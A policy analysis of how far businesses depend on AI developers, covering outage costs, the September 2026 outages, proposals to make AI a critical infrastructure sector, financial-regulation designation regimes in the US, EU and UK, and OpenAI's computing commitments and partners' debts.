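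Another study of the ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, compared only the four days before it with the four days after and found no significant overall change in output. Both results could be right, since programmers can spend a few days on other tasks, but a month of delays is more likely to show up in measured output. Some Italians also evaded the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a quick rise in the use of VPNs and Tor, tools that hide a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it had made little difference to their estimate.

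A similar ban today could do more damage, because programmers now use AI for much more of their work, or less, because ChatGPT has stronger competitors.

### Which providers businesses pay

In October 2026, 44.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Only 56.8 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* had earlier put the overlap at 16 percent of businesses, up from 8 percent a year before.

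Ramp's data probably undercount Google because many firms get Gemini as part of their office software. Menlo Ventures estimated shares of spending on APIs, which let a company's own software send requests to a model, at 55 percent for Anthropic, 31 percent for OpenAI and 9 percent for Google.

Okta, which sells software for managing employees' logins, analysed more than 20,000 organisations and found that most used more than one AI platform in June 2026. Okta seems to count Microsoft 365 as an AI platform, so a firm with ordinary office software and one chatbot may be counted as using two.

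A firm that pays two AI providers may still lack a backup. If its engineers use Claude and its sales team uses ChatGPT, each team may not know how to do its work with the other product. But the firm already has contracts with both companies and has probably done security reviews of both, so it can skip some of the slowest steps in a switch.

Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers came from another AI vendor. It argues that changing models is much easier than replacing a customer database or accounting system.

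### Switching when agents do the work

In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian writes that the cost of switching between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is minimal. This is plausible for an individual programmer, because the code stays in the firm's own storage, where either company's agent can read it, and the programmer checks the result.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. If the shop switches to another developer's model, staff may have to rewrite the instructions they spent months adding to correct the old model's mistakes. The software that connects the agent to the order database may also use a format specific to the old developer. The agent has its own login and can issue refunds up to a set limit, so the shop's security team has to decide whether to give another company's model the same permissions.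 Staff then have to run the new agent on old complaints and check its decisions before it handles real money.

The shop could prepare a second agent and retest it every month. This would take staff time, and a second agent with access to the payment system would give attackers another target. It might be cheaper to keep enough trained staff to handle urgent refunds by hand.

The number of firms in the shop's position may be growing quickly. In October, customer support made up 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8 percent in June.

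### The outages of September 2026

On the morning of September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at overlapping times. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it was unusual for all three to go down at once. According to Kapoor's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (2026), more than 43,000 users reported problems with ChatGPT to the tracking site Downdetector, and some reported trouble with Gemini.

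Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' own accounts. OpenAI said a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, and recorded a second period of errors later. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours after an outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

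Construction work in Memphis had hit a power line, as Yang reported in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, citing The Information. SpaceX said the failure also affected Anthropic and Google, which rent computing power from it. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for one SpaceX data centre, Colossus 1, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). No public evidence connects ChatGPT's routing error to the Memphis failure.

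A business that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup could therefore have lost both that morning. Anthropic had turned to SpaceX because it was short of computing power, and its customers had complained in the spring about frequent outages and usage limits. The deal gave Anthropic more capacity but also made Claude and Grok vulnerable to the same accident.

Claude failed again on September 29, at 10 a.m. in New York. Anthropic had the original errors under control after 36 minutes, but a second fault stopped many people from signing in or starting new work. Most services were back within an hour of the first errors, though some messages may have been lost (Claude Status, *Elevated errors on claude.ai*, 2026). The outage was fairly typical in length. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, which relies on users' complaints, recorded 17 incidents in the year to August 2026, averaging 49 minutes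 and totaling about 14 hours.

Public figures are lacking on how much work people lost in these outages and how many switched to a competitor. The best measurements come from stock markets, which record the time of every trade. Singapore Management University describes a study by its researchers that found US trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent during ChatGPT outages in 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, reports a 5.6 percent fall in trading volume among small investors. Both results show that some investors waited for ChatGPT or did without it. The loss was not necessarily as large as the fall in trading, because an investor can often make the same trade an hour later.

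### Calculating the loss

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of what a firm loses when its provider fails:

Output lost per hour = hourly value of work × share of work done with the provider × proportional gain from AI × share that cannot switch in time

The hourly value of work is the value of what the staff would produce in an hour without AI. The share of work done with the provider is the fraction of that work for which they normally use its models. The proportional gain is how much more of that work they produce with AI than without it, so a gain of 20 percent means 120 reports instead of 100. The share that cannot switch in time is the fraction of the AI-assisted work that staff cannot move to another model before the outage ends.

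Consider a hypothetical firm of 1,000 people who would each produce $100 of work an hour without AI, or $100,000 an hour in total. They use a large AI provider for 60 percent of their work and a small one for 20 percent, and AI raises output on the work done with each provider by 20 percent. These numbers are illustrative.

| Share that cannot switch in time | Hourly loss if the large provider fails | Hourly loss if the small provider fails |
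|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,200 | $400 |
| 50% | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| 90% | $10,800 | $3,600 |

Suppose a small AI provider does a third as much of the work as a large one, but staff can easily replace only the large one. An hour without the large provider then costs $1,200, and an hour without the small one costs $3,600. A regulator who looked only at market share would misjudge which outage costs more.

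Short outages cost little in either case. If the small provider were down for 14 working hours in a year, the firm would lose about $50,000 of the roughly $200 million its staff produce annually. Much longer outages would be more serious, but the share of work that cannot switch providers should shrink as the outage continues. A programmer may need five minutes to open another tool, while moving the shop's refund agent to another provider might take several weeks of work.

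The Italian ban provides a rough estimate of the product of the last three terms, which was 6.4 percent for programmers. Many combinations would produce that figure. For example, programmers might use ChatGPT for 40 percent of their work, gain 20 percent in output on that work, and be unable to replace ChatGPT for 80 percent of it.

### What the formula misses

People who use AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. All ten participants in the South Korean study said AI had held back their skills, and the programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Suppose a worker produced 100 reports before AI and 120 with it, but after a year could produce only 90 without it. An outage would then reduce output by 30 reports instead of 20. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that lost skills can cancel the gain from AI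 entirely, even without an outage. That result is theoretical, and Bonabi and colleagues found that AI helped with one skill, since programmers took up new languages less often when they lost ChatGPT.

The formula also assumes that work continues more slowly when AI stops. If an AI agent handles a shop's refunds and nobody is available to replace it, the shop loses the whole service, not just the extra speed. Other work may stop too, such as restocking at a warehouse that is waiting for approved returns. For a process like this, the calculation should use the full value of the work instead of the gain from AI.

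The share that can switch depends on how many others switch at the same time. One firm can move from Claude to OpenAI's models in an afternoon, but if all of Anthropic's API customers moved together, OpenAI would have to handle nearly three times its usual business, based on Menlo's spending shares. Spending is only a rough guide to computing load because prices differ. Anthropic's trouble in the spring shows that a developer can run short of capacity through its own growth, even without a sudden influx of a competitor's customers.

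### Whether one developer is indispensable

AI could raise a firm's output by a fifth without any single developer being indispensable to it. A developer is indispensable only if much of the firm's work still cannot move to another provider after the first hours or days of an outage. Most businesses could probably move most of their work by then. Their choices of provider change quickly. The share of Ramp's business customers paying OpenAI fell from 36.8 percent in December 2025 to 32.3 percent in April 2026, then rose to 40.6 percent by October. When the government order of June 2026 cut off access to Anthropic's newest models, customers could still use its older ones.

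The exceptions are likely to be firms whose agents have taken over a whole job and whose staff can no longer do it. Even these firms may find the model fairly easy to replace. Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheaper, faster models, which firms don't need a leading developer to supply. Approving, connecting and testing the replacement is harder, but a firm can do much of that before its provider fails.

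## Critical infrastructure status in the United States

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economic security, or its public health or safety. This definition depends on what happens when a system stops working, so it fits functional centrality much better than capability risk.

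### The 16 sectors and their lead agencies

The president decides which parts of the economy count as critical infrastructure. The current list has 16 sectors, including energy, water, healthcare and information technology, but none for AI. Each sector has a lead agency, known as a Sector Risk Management Agency, which helps companies in the sector prepare for attacks and disasters. The Department of Energy, for example, is the lead agency for energy. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the lead agency for eight sectors and coordinates work across all 16. President Biden renewed this system in a 2024 memorandum, NSM-22.

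The 16 sectors are very broad. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, a critique from early 2024, points out that the chemical sector includes perfume and car paint, and that the commercial facilities sector includes casinos and hotels. By CISA's figures, three of the sectors make up more than half of the US economy. This breadth made some sense at first, because the government created the sectors to share information about threats, and including too many companies did little harm. It began to matter more in 2022, when Congress attached duties to sector membership through a law on reporting cyberattacks.

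### Choosing the most important companies

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, proposed a much shorter list of "systemically important critical infrastructure". CISA later began mapping such companies itself under then-director Jen Easterly, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

By November 2026 CISA had chosen about 100 companies for talks on protecting their systems. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, explained the method to Starks (2026) in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*. First, a government working group listed the companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence. CISA then compared this list with five to six years of intelligence on what foreign hackers seemed to value, such as networks they had quietly entered to prepare for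 a later attack. Companies that appeared in both came first. The talks cover how a company could cut itself off from other networks during an attack and recover afterwards.

CISA has not named the companies, and there is no public evidence that any AI developer is among them. A frontier developer would probably do well on the second test, because foreign governments and competitors want its models. The first would be harder, since most hospitals, schools and businesses could probably replace one developer's model with another's.

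A developer could also join the talks as a supplier. Andersen said that if CISA decided a port was especially important, it would talk to the port's energy and telecommunications providers too. CISA could do the same with an AI developer if the port relied on that developer's model to schedule ships.

This method suits an agency that defends against attacks, but it would miss a vital company that hackers had ignored. The AI outages of September 2026, for example, involved no known attacker.

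### The proposal for an AI sector

In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the president to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector. Its paper, *The Invisible Backbone*, proposes a sector that includes any organisation, facility, technology or industry "whose primary purpose is the development, training, deployment, and operation of AI systems". This would cover AI developers, the data centres that run their models, the makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to users. The electricity grid would stay in the energy sector, but a power plant built for an AI data centre would belong to the AI sector.

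The group first argues that AI has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can poison the training data so that a model misbehaves in ways that are hard to notice. Attackers can also steal the model file, or copy much of the model's ability through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers.

The second argument is that many products rely on a few models, so a fault in one model could disrupt many products at once. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *SoK*, a survey of research on AI in infrastructure, that otherwise unconnected operators can fail together if they share an AI supplier. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions did no damage, but only because the attacker had made a syntax error.

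The third argument is that AI and other infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. Banks use AI to detect fraud and utilities use it to plan maintenance, while AI data centres need electricity and fibre-optic cables. Most of these data centres have only short-term backup power, and an attack on a specialised substation could shut one down for months. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

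Of these dangers, poisoned models and damaged data centres fit the legal definition better than model theft does, because they can disable services that people rely on. A foreign government that stole a model might gain a dangerous ability, but the theft would not disrupt a hospital using that model. The group also offers more evidence that people use AI than that they depend on it. In a 2024 survey it cites, 64 percent of federal employees used AI at least several times a week.

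The case for designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector is stronger than the case for treating any particular AI developer as infrastructure, because it does not require any one developer to be irreplaceable. The test for a sector is what would happen if much of it failed together. In that situation, being able to switch from Claude to ChatGPT might not help a customer.

The group wants a presidential memorandum that would:

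- give AI a lead agency, which the group thinks should be CISA;
- add AI to the national risk plan that the president receives every two years;
- let the lead agency develop security and resilience standards with industry;
- bring AI companies together with companies from the sectors they depend on or serve;
- identify systemically important AI companies, so that they get help first;
- direct intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share what they can with companies;
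- let the lead agency coordinate financing, faster permits and powers such as the Defense Production Act.

The last item is meant to secure supply chains and speed up construction, but it could worry developers because Hegseth threatened to use the same law, the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic. The group separately asks Congress to fund research on AI security and to have CISA set up a task force that would audit AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards.

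### What designation brings

Designation mainly brings help, much of it free. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists real-time threat intelligence, help responding to attacks and keeping services running, security software, and access to a federal network-monitoring system. Companies in a designated sector also get a lead agency to call and a council where they can plan together.

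If the president designated AI as critical infrastructure and criminals then broke into a developer's systems, the lead agency could send experts, warn other developers and alert the hospitals that used the model. But the developer could still double its prices, turn customers away or retire the model on 60 days' notice. It would not need a licence to release its next model, and it would not have to tell the public what had gone wrong. The status also would not stop a government department from excluding the company as a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

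Designation could bring one binding duty, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. The 2022 law will require this of many companies in the critical sectors, but CISA has to write the detailed rules first. It proposed them in April 2024 and was still holding meetings in May 2026 on how to narrow their scope and reduce the burden (CISA, 2026). The reports will go to the government, not the public. A developer's decision to retire a model would not count as a cyber incident, however much it disrupted customers.

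For almost 20 years, a framework called CIPAC let companies on the councils advise the government without the open meetings that US law usually requires of advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025. The oil and gas industry then stopped giving the government its working group's findings on cyber threats, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

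CISA launched a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026, initially for two years. It has separate types of council for sectors, regions, industries that do not fit a single sector, and problems that affect several sectors. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop article by a former CISA official, suggests AI threats as a subject for the last type. Council meetings are private, but people can request records under the Freedom of Information Act.

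Under the old system, companies mostly ran their own councils. CISA now approves the councils' members and leaders, and HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* warns that this could make discussions less candid. An AI developer in a dispute with the administration might also wonder whether it would get a seat.

### Where binding security duties come from

Companies in some sectors must meet strict security rules, but those rules come from other laws, contracts or industry bodies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares several sets of these rules.

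| Who must comply | What the rules protect | What makes them binding |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk chemical facilities | Dangerous chemicals | A federal law, which expired in 2023 |
| Nuclear power plants | Reactors and nuclear material | A federal law; operators need a licence |
| Large electricity companies | The power grid | A 2005 law that gave force to industry standards |
| Healthcare providers, insurers and clearinghouses | Patients' health information | HIPAA, a federal law |
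| Defence contractors | Classified and other sensitive information | An executive order and contract terms |
| Cloud companies that serve federal agencies | Government data | A condition of selling to those agencies |
| Shops, banks and payment processors | Payment card data | Rules of an industry body |

Critical infrastructure status does little by itself. The chemical industry is still one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but CISA can no longer enforce security standards at high-risk chemical facilities because the law that gave it that power expired.

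After a 1965 blackout cut off power to more than 30 million people, electricity companies created voluntary reliability standards, but some did not fully follow them. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Of the rules in the study, these come closest to requiring a company to keep a service running. Most of the others protect information or dangerous materials.

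A binding rule also needs someone to check that companies follow it. The Pentagon once let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Attackers breached Change Healthcare in 2024 through a login page that also lacked it, although HIPAA already applied to the company. The federal office that enforces HIPAA lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose.

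Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI. Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, with inspections and fines. The government could buy only from developers that meet its standards, or the industry could certify its own members. The last option is voluntary cooperation. They expect the first option to provide the most security at the highest cost. They base this judgement on how the rules work, because they found too little public data to tell which existing systems had made companies more secure.

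All four options aim mainly to stop people from stealing, misusing or tampering with models. If Congress wanted to require continuity of service, it would have to write a separate duty.

### The administration's response

The White House has shown no public sign of taking up the proposal for an AI sector. In 2025 it ordered a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, but in February 2026 Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that officials and companies were still discussing the centre and had no completion date. An executive order in June 2026 gave CISA a part in getting AI security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The proposal would instead treat AI itself as infrastructure to be protected.

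The Washington Examiner reported that in October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force says it will make sure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

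CISA has also become much weaker. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has lost about a third of its staff under Trump and has cut back its help to infrastructure operators. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) reports that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. The free help that comes with designation is less useful if CISA has too few people to provide it.

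### Whether AI needs its own sector

Existing sectors may already cover much of AI. Data centres belong to the information technology sector, and a company that sells software over the internet arguably does too. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that he expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, perhaps as part of an existing sector. He added that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to the existing sectors, which would be much quicker than creating a new one.

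CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy, which includes biotechnology, as possible critical infrastructure sectors, but Biden's 2024 memorandum added neither. Officials said space was already part of many sectors and the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. The first reason seems to apply to AI as well, especially since Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses how many sectors use it.

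The group replies that space already had regulators, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. It adds that poisoned training data and stolen models are new kinds of risk. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) objects that data centres have no designation of their own. These are good reasons to give some agency clear responsibility for AI, but the government could do that within the information technology sector, which CISA already leads.

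The proposed definition is also too broad to identify the companies that matter most. It would include a three-person start-up whose chatbot nobody relies on, because it classifies companies by their purpose rather than by how much others depend on them. This does little harm if membership brings only warnings and advice, but if Congress later attached costly duties to the whole sector, the start-up might have to meet rules meant for OpenAI. To address this, the group proposes having CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology sort AI systems by risk, and keeping a separate list of systemically important companies. That shorter list would provide most of the benefit, and CISA has shown with its list of 100 companies that it can draw one up without creating a new sector.

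Hayden predicts a turf war over which agency would lead an AI sector. The Commerce and Treasury departments have had more influence than CISA over the administration's AI policy. Under CISA's *Federal Senior Leadership Council Charter* (2024), the lead agencies coordinate through a council that works by consensus, so a dispute among them could drag on. Jessica Maksimov, a co-author of the proposal, answers that CISA is the natural choice because it already works across the whole government, though this argument was stronger before the staff cuts. Commerce has more recent experience with frontier models, having tested OpenAI's Sol before its public release, but it also imposed the poorly explained shutdown of Anthropic's models in June.

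Even with a clear leader, a new sector might not work well. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, said the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". He still expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated critical infrastructure one day. Frontier developers might be easier to organise than most industries because there are few of them, and Mitch and colleagues note that this could allow rules better suited to each company. The advantage would shrink if the same council also had to represent chipmakers, data centre owners and every AI start-up.

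## Financial regulation: firms and suppliers whose failure would spread

Critical infrastructure status brings a company few duties, but financial regulators can single out firms and impose strict duties on them. US law lets regulators designate a financial firm whose collapse would spread losses to others, while EU and UK law lets them designate a technology supplier that many financial firms depend on. A large AI developer could harm others in either way, by failing to pay its suppliers or by no longer serving its customers.

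### Firms whose own collapse would spread

The day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, the US government rescued AIG, an insurer that owed large sums to banks around the world. AIG was not a bank, so the Federal Reserve did not supervise it. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of the main US financial regulators.

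The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can put a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. Two-thirds of its voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs it. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) sets out the two possible grounds. Either the company's financial distress could threaten US financial stability, or its activities could, for example because of their size, concentration or connections with other firms.

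The Federal Reserve then examines the company and sets minimum levels of capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) and of cash or assets the company can sell quickly. The company must also run stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession, and write a "living will" explaining how it could go bankrupt in an orderly way. These duties protect the company's creditors but do not require it to keep selling any particular product.

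FSOC has designated four companies in this way, all in 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. None of them is still designated, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

### MetLife's challenge and the higher bar

MetLife, a life insurer, sued soon after its designation in December 2014, and a federal judge ruled for it in 2016. FSOC's guidance had committed it to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but FSOC had assumed that MetLife was already in distress and asked what would happen next. The judge also faulted FSOC for refusing to consider what designation would cost the company.

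The point about costs is reasonable, but the point about vulnerability is harder to apply because companies that cause financial crises often look safe beforehand. AIG, for example, had a high credit rating until the day before its rescue. The appeals court never ruled, because FSOC dropped its appeal in 2018, after a change of administration.

FSOC's guidance has changed with the party in power ever since. The first Trump administration made designation harder in 2019, the Biden administration made it easier in 2023, and on March 25, 2026, FSOC voted unanimously to propose making it harder again. Under the proposal, FSOC would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurred, and would consider designating a single company only if that failed. It would estimate how likely the company was to fall into financial distress, and designate it only if the benefits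 justified the costs. The company and its regulators would generally have 180 days to fix the problem before designation.

The proposal would also redefine a threat to financial stability. The current guidance refers to events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy, while the new version would require a threat of "severe damage" to the economy. FSOC concedes that the extra steps may delay action against a threat that designation would address better.

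Some regulators on FSOC doubt that it should designate companies at all. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation chair Travis Hill says in American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* that designation means "picking winners and losers". He also doubts that rules written for large banks suit other kinds of business.

FSOC had not finished the guidance by July 15, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The account of its next meeting, on September 29, mentions no vote on the guidance (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026)). In any case, FSOC has not been using its power to designate companies. Auditors found that its designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024 because FSOC had no company to consider.

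### Why AI developers fall outside the US power

CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) explains that FSOC's power to designate nonbank companies covers only those "primarily engaged in financial activities". The Dodd-Frank Act sets the threshold at 85 percent of a company's revenue or assets. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and access to models, so neither comes close to that threshold. FSOC could not use this power to designate Anthropic even if every US bank relied on Claude.

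The Financial Stability Oversight Council can study dangers that arise outside finance, and it has a working group on AI. If it found such a danger, it could warn bank regulators or recommend a new law to Congress. A 1962 law lets US bank regulators examine some companies that do work for banks, but the United States has no general system for designating the technology suppliers that banks share.

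### Suppliers that many financial firms share

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since January 2025. It covers suppliers of information technology to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses. EU supervisors decide whether a supplier is critical by asking four questions:

- How badly would a large failure at the supplier disrupt financial services?
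- How important are the financial firms that rely on it?
- Do those firms use it for critical or important functions?
- How hard would it be to replace?

A 2024 European Commission regulation sets numerical thresholds for the first question. The supplier must support critical or important functions at 10 percent or more of the firms in a category, such as banks, and those firms must hold 10 percent or more of the category's assets. In a category of 4,000 banks, the supplier would need to support such functions at 400 or more. Supervisors then look more closely at the suppliers that pass these initial tests. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how supervisors use registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts.

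The UK Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how essential the supplier's services are and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them, but the test has no numerical threshold. A designation usually starts with a recommendation from a regulator and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

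| | US systemic designation | EU critical suppliers | UK critical third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Financial companies other than banks | Technology suppliers to financial firms | Suppliers of any service to financial firms |
| Numerical threshold | 85% of revenue or assets from finance | 10% of the firms in a category and 10% of its assets | None |
| Companies on the latest list | None | 19 | 9 |
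| What the duties protect | The company's ability to pay its debts | The service | The service |

The EU named its 19 suppliers in November 2025. They include cloud providers, data centre operators, network companies and makers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The UK started in July 2026 with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the UK added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 that November. The UK included BlackRock because other financial institutions use its investment software.

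No company is on either list for developing AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all train models, but regulators chose them for their cloud services. A committee of the British Parliament had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026).

This may change as banks use more AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53 percent of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). An outside supplier could be a small software company that builds on someone else's model, so the figure does not show that one developer supports half of these systems. Under DORA, supervisors must also count firms that depend on a supplier indirectly,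 through a subcontractor. The EU registers might therefore be the first good evidence of how far an industry depends on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What regulators may inspect and require

UK regulators can gather information from a critical third party, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that the supplier must manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. The supplier must also test how it would cope with severe disruption. As a last resort, regulators can stop it from serving financial firms.

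EU supervisors can demand documents from a supplier and inspect its premises. If it does not cooperate, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. Their recommendations for fixing a weakness are not binding. National regulators can make banks stop using a supplier that ignores the recommendations, but this threat works only if the banks can switch to another supplier.

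Both systems oversee only the services a supplier provides to the financial sector. If the UK designated OpenAI, regulators could ask how it tests updates to a model that banks use to detect fraud, but they could not set the price of ChatGPT or decide whether OpenAI should release a more dangerous model. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but mainly for dangers that come from a model's abilities.

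Under DORA, a financial firm that uses outside technology for a critical function must have an exit plan, and the contract must oblige the supplier to continue the service while the firm moves elsewhere. This rule is one of DORA's most useful for AI, and it applies whether or not the supplier itself is critical. A hospital with the same protection would not have to rely on a developer's standard 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

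### What OpenAI owes and to whom

OpenAI had no debt on March 31, 2026, but it had promised to buy about $665 billion of goods and services, mostly computing power. It spent only $46 million on its own buildings and equipment in one quarter, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Other companies build the data centres, and OpenAI agrees to rent them.

PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) put the total at more than $1.15 trillion in April, including $300 billion for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft. This is much higher than OpenAI's own figure, probably because it counts announced deals that do not fully bind the company. The Oracle contract alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, while OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month.

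OpenAI told investors in February that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, but a July presentation put its computing bill at $856 billion (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI also lowered its cash burn forecast to $278 billion, so it expects revenue to grow faster than it previously expected.

Several of OpenAI's suppliers are also its investors. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells it cloud computing. In February, Nvidia, whose chips fill many of the data centres, was close to investing $30 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (2026). If OpenAI failed, these companies would lose a major customer and the value of their shares in it at the same time.

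Anthropic is in a similar position, with about $800 billion of commitments, according to *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these long commitments with customers who can leave at any time. A developer whose customers can easily leave is less central to the economy but more likely to fail, because its bills stay the same when its revenue falls.

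### The dispute over government backing

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance AI chips and data centres. Such a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper, because the government would repay lenders if the borrower could not. After an outcry, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

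David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

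Critics saw the episode as an attempt to use claims of national importance to get public money, and there is some evidence for this. Altman had recently said in an interview that he expected the government to become AI's insurer of last resort. In October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to support equipment manufacturers with grants, loans and loan guarantees. But helping a whole industry build factories is different from promising to rescue OpenAI, and the company did not get such a promise.

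A government loan guarantee is valuable even if nobody uses it. If it cut the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 9 percent to 6 percent, the borrower would save $300 million a year. Lenders would also have less reason to check whether the project made sense. Investors may accept lower returns even without a formal guarantee if they believe the government would not dare let the company fail. One aim of the Dodd-Frank Act was to end such expectations.

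A simple test of a company's claim to be indispensable is whether it would accept the duties that come with that status. MetLife went to court to avoid being called systemically important, because the label brought bank-like rules and no promise of money. A developer that asked for public backing but refused to hold more cash or let regulators inspect it would be seeking the benefits of the status without its duties.

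Sacks's argument is strong for OpenAI's customers, since most could move to Claude or Gemini. It is weaker for the companies that built data centres for OpenAI. If OpenAI failed because a competitor had a better model, that competitor would need more computing power and could rent the empty data centres. But if it failed because businesses were spending much less on AI than investors had expected, other developers would be in trouble too, and nobody would want the data centres.

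### How the debts compare with those of 2008

In November 2025 the Financial Times counted $96 billion of OpenAI-linked debt at the company's partners (Fortune, 2025). SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had together borrowed $30 billion, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data centre builder Crusoe had borrowed another $28 billion. Oracle and another builder, Vantage, were still negotiating the other $38 billion with banks. The total is less than a sixth of the $613 billion that Lehman Brothers alone owed when it failed.

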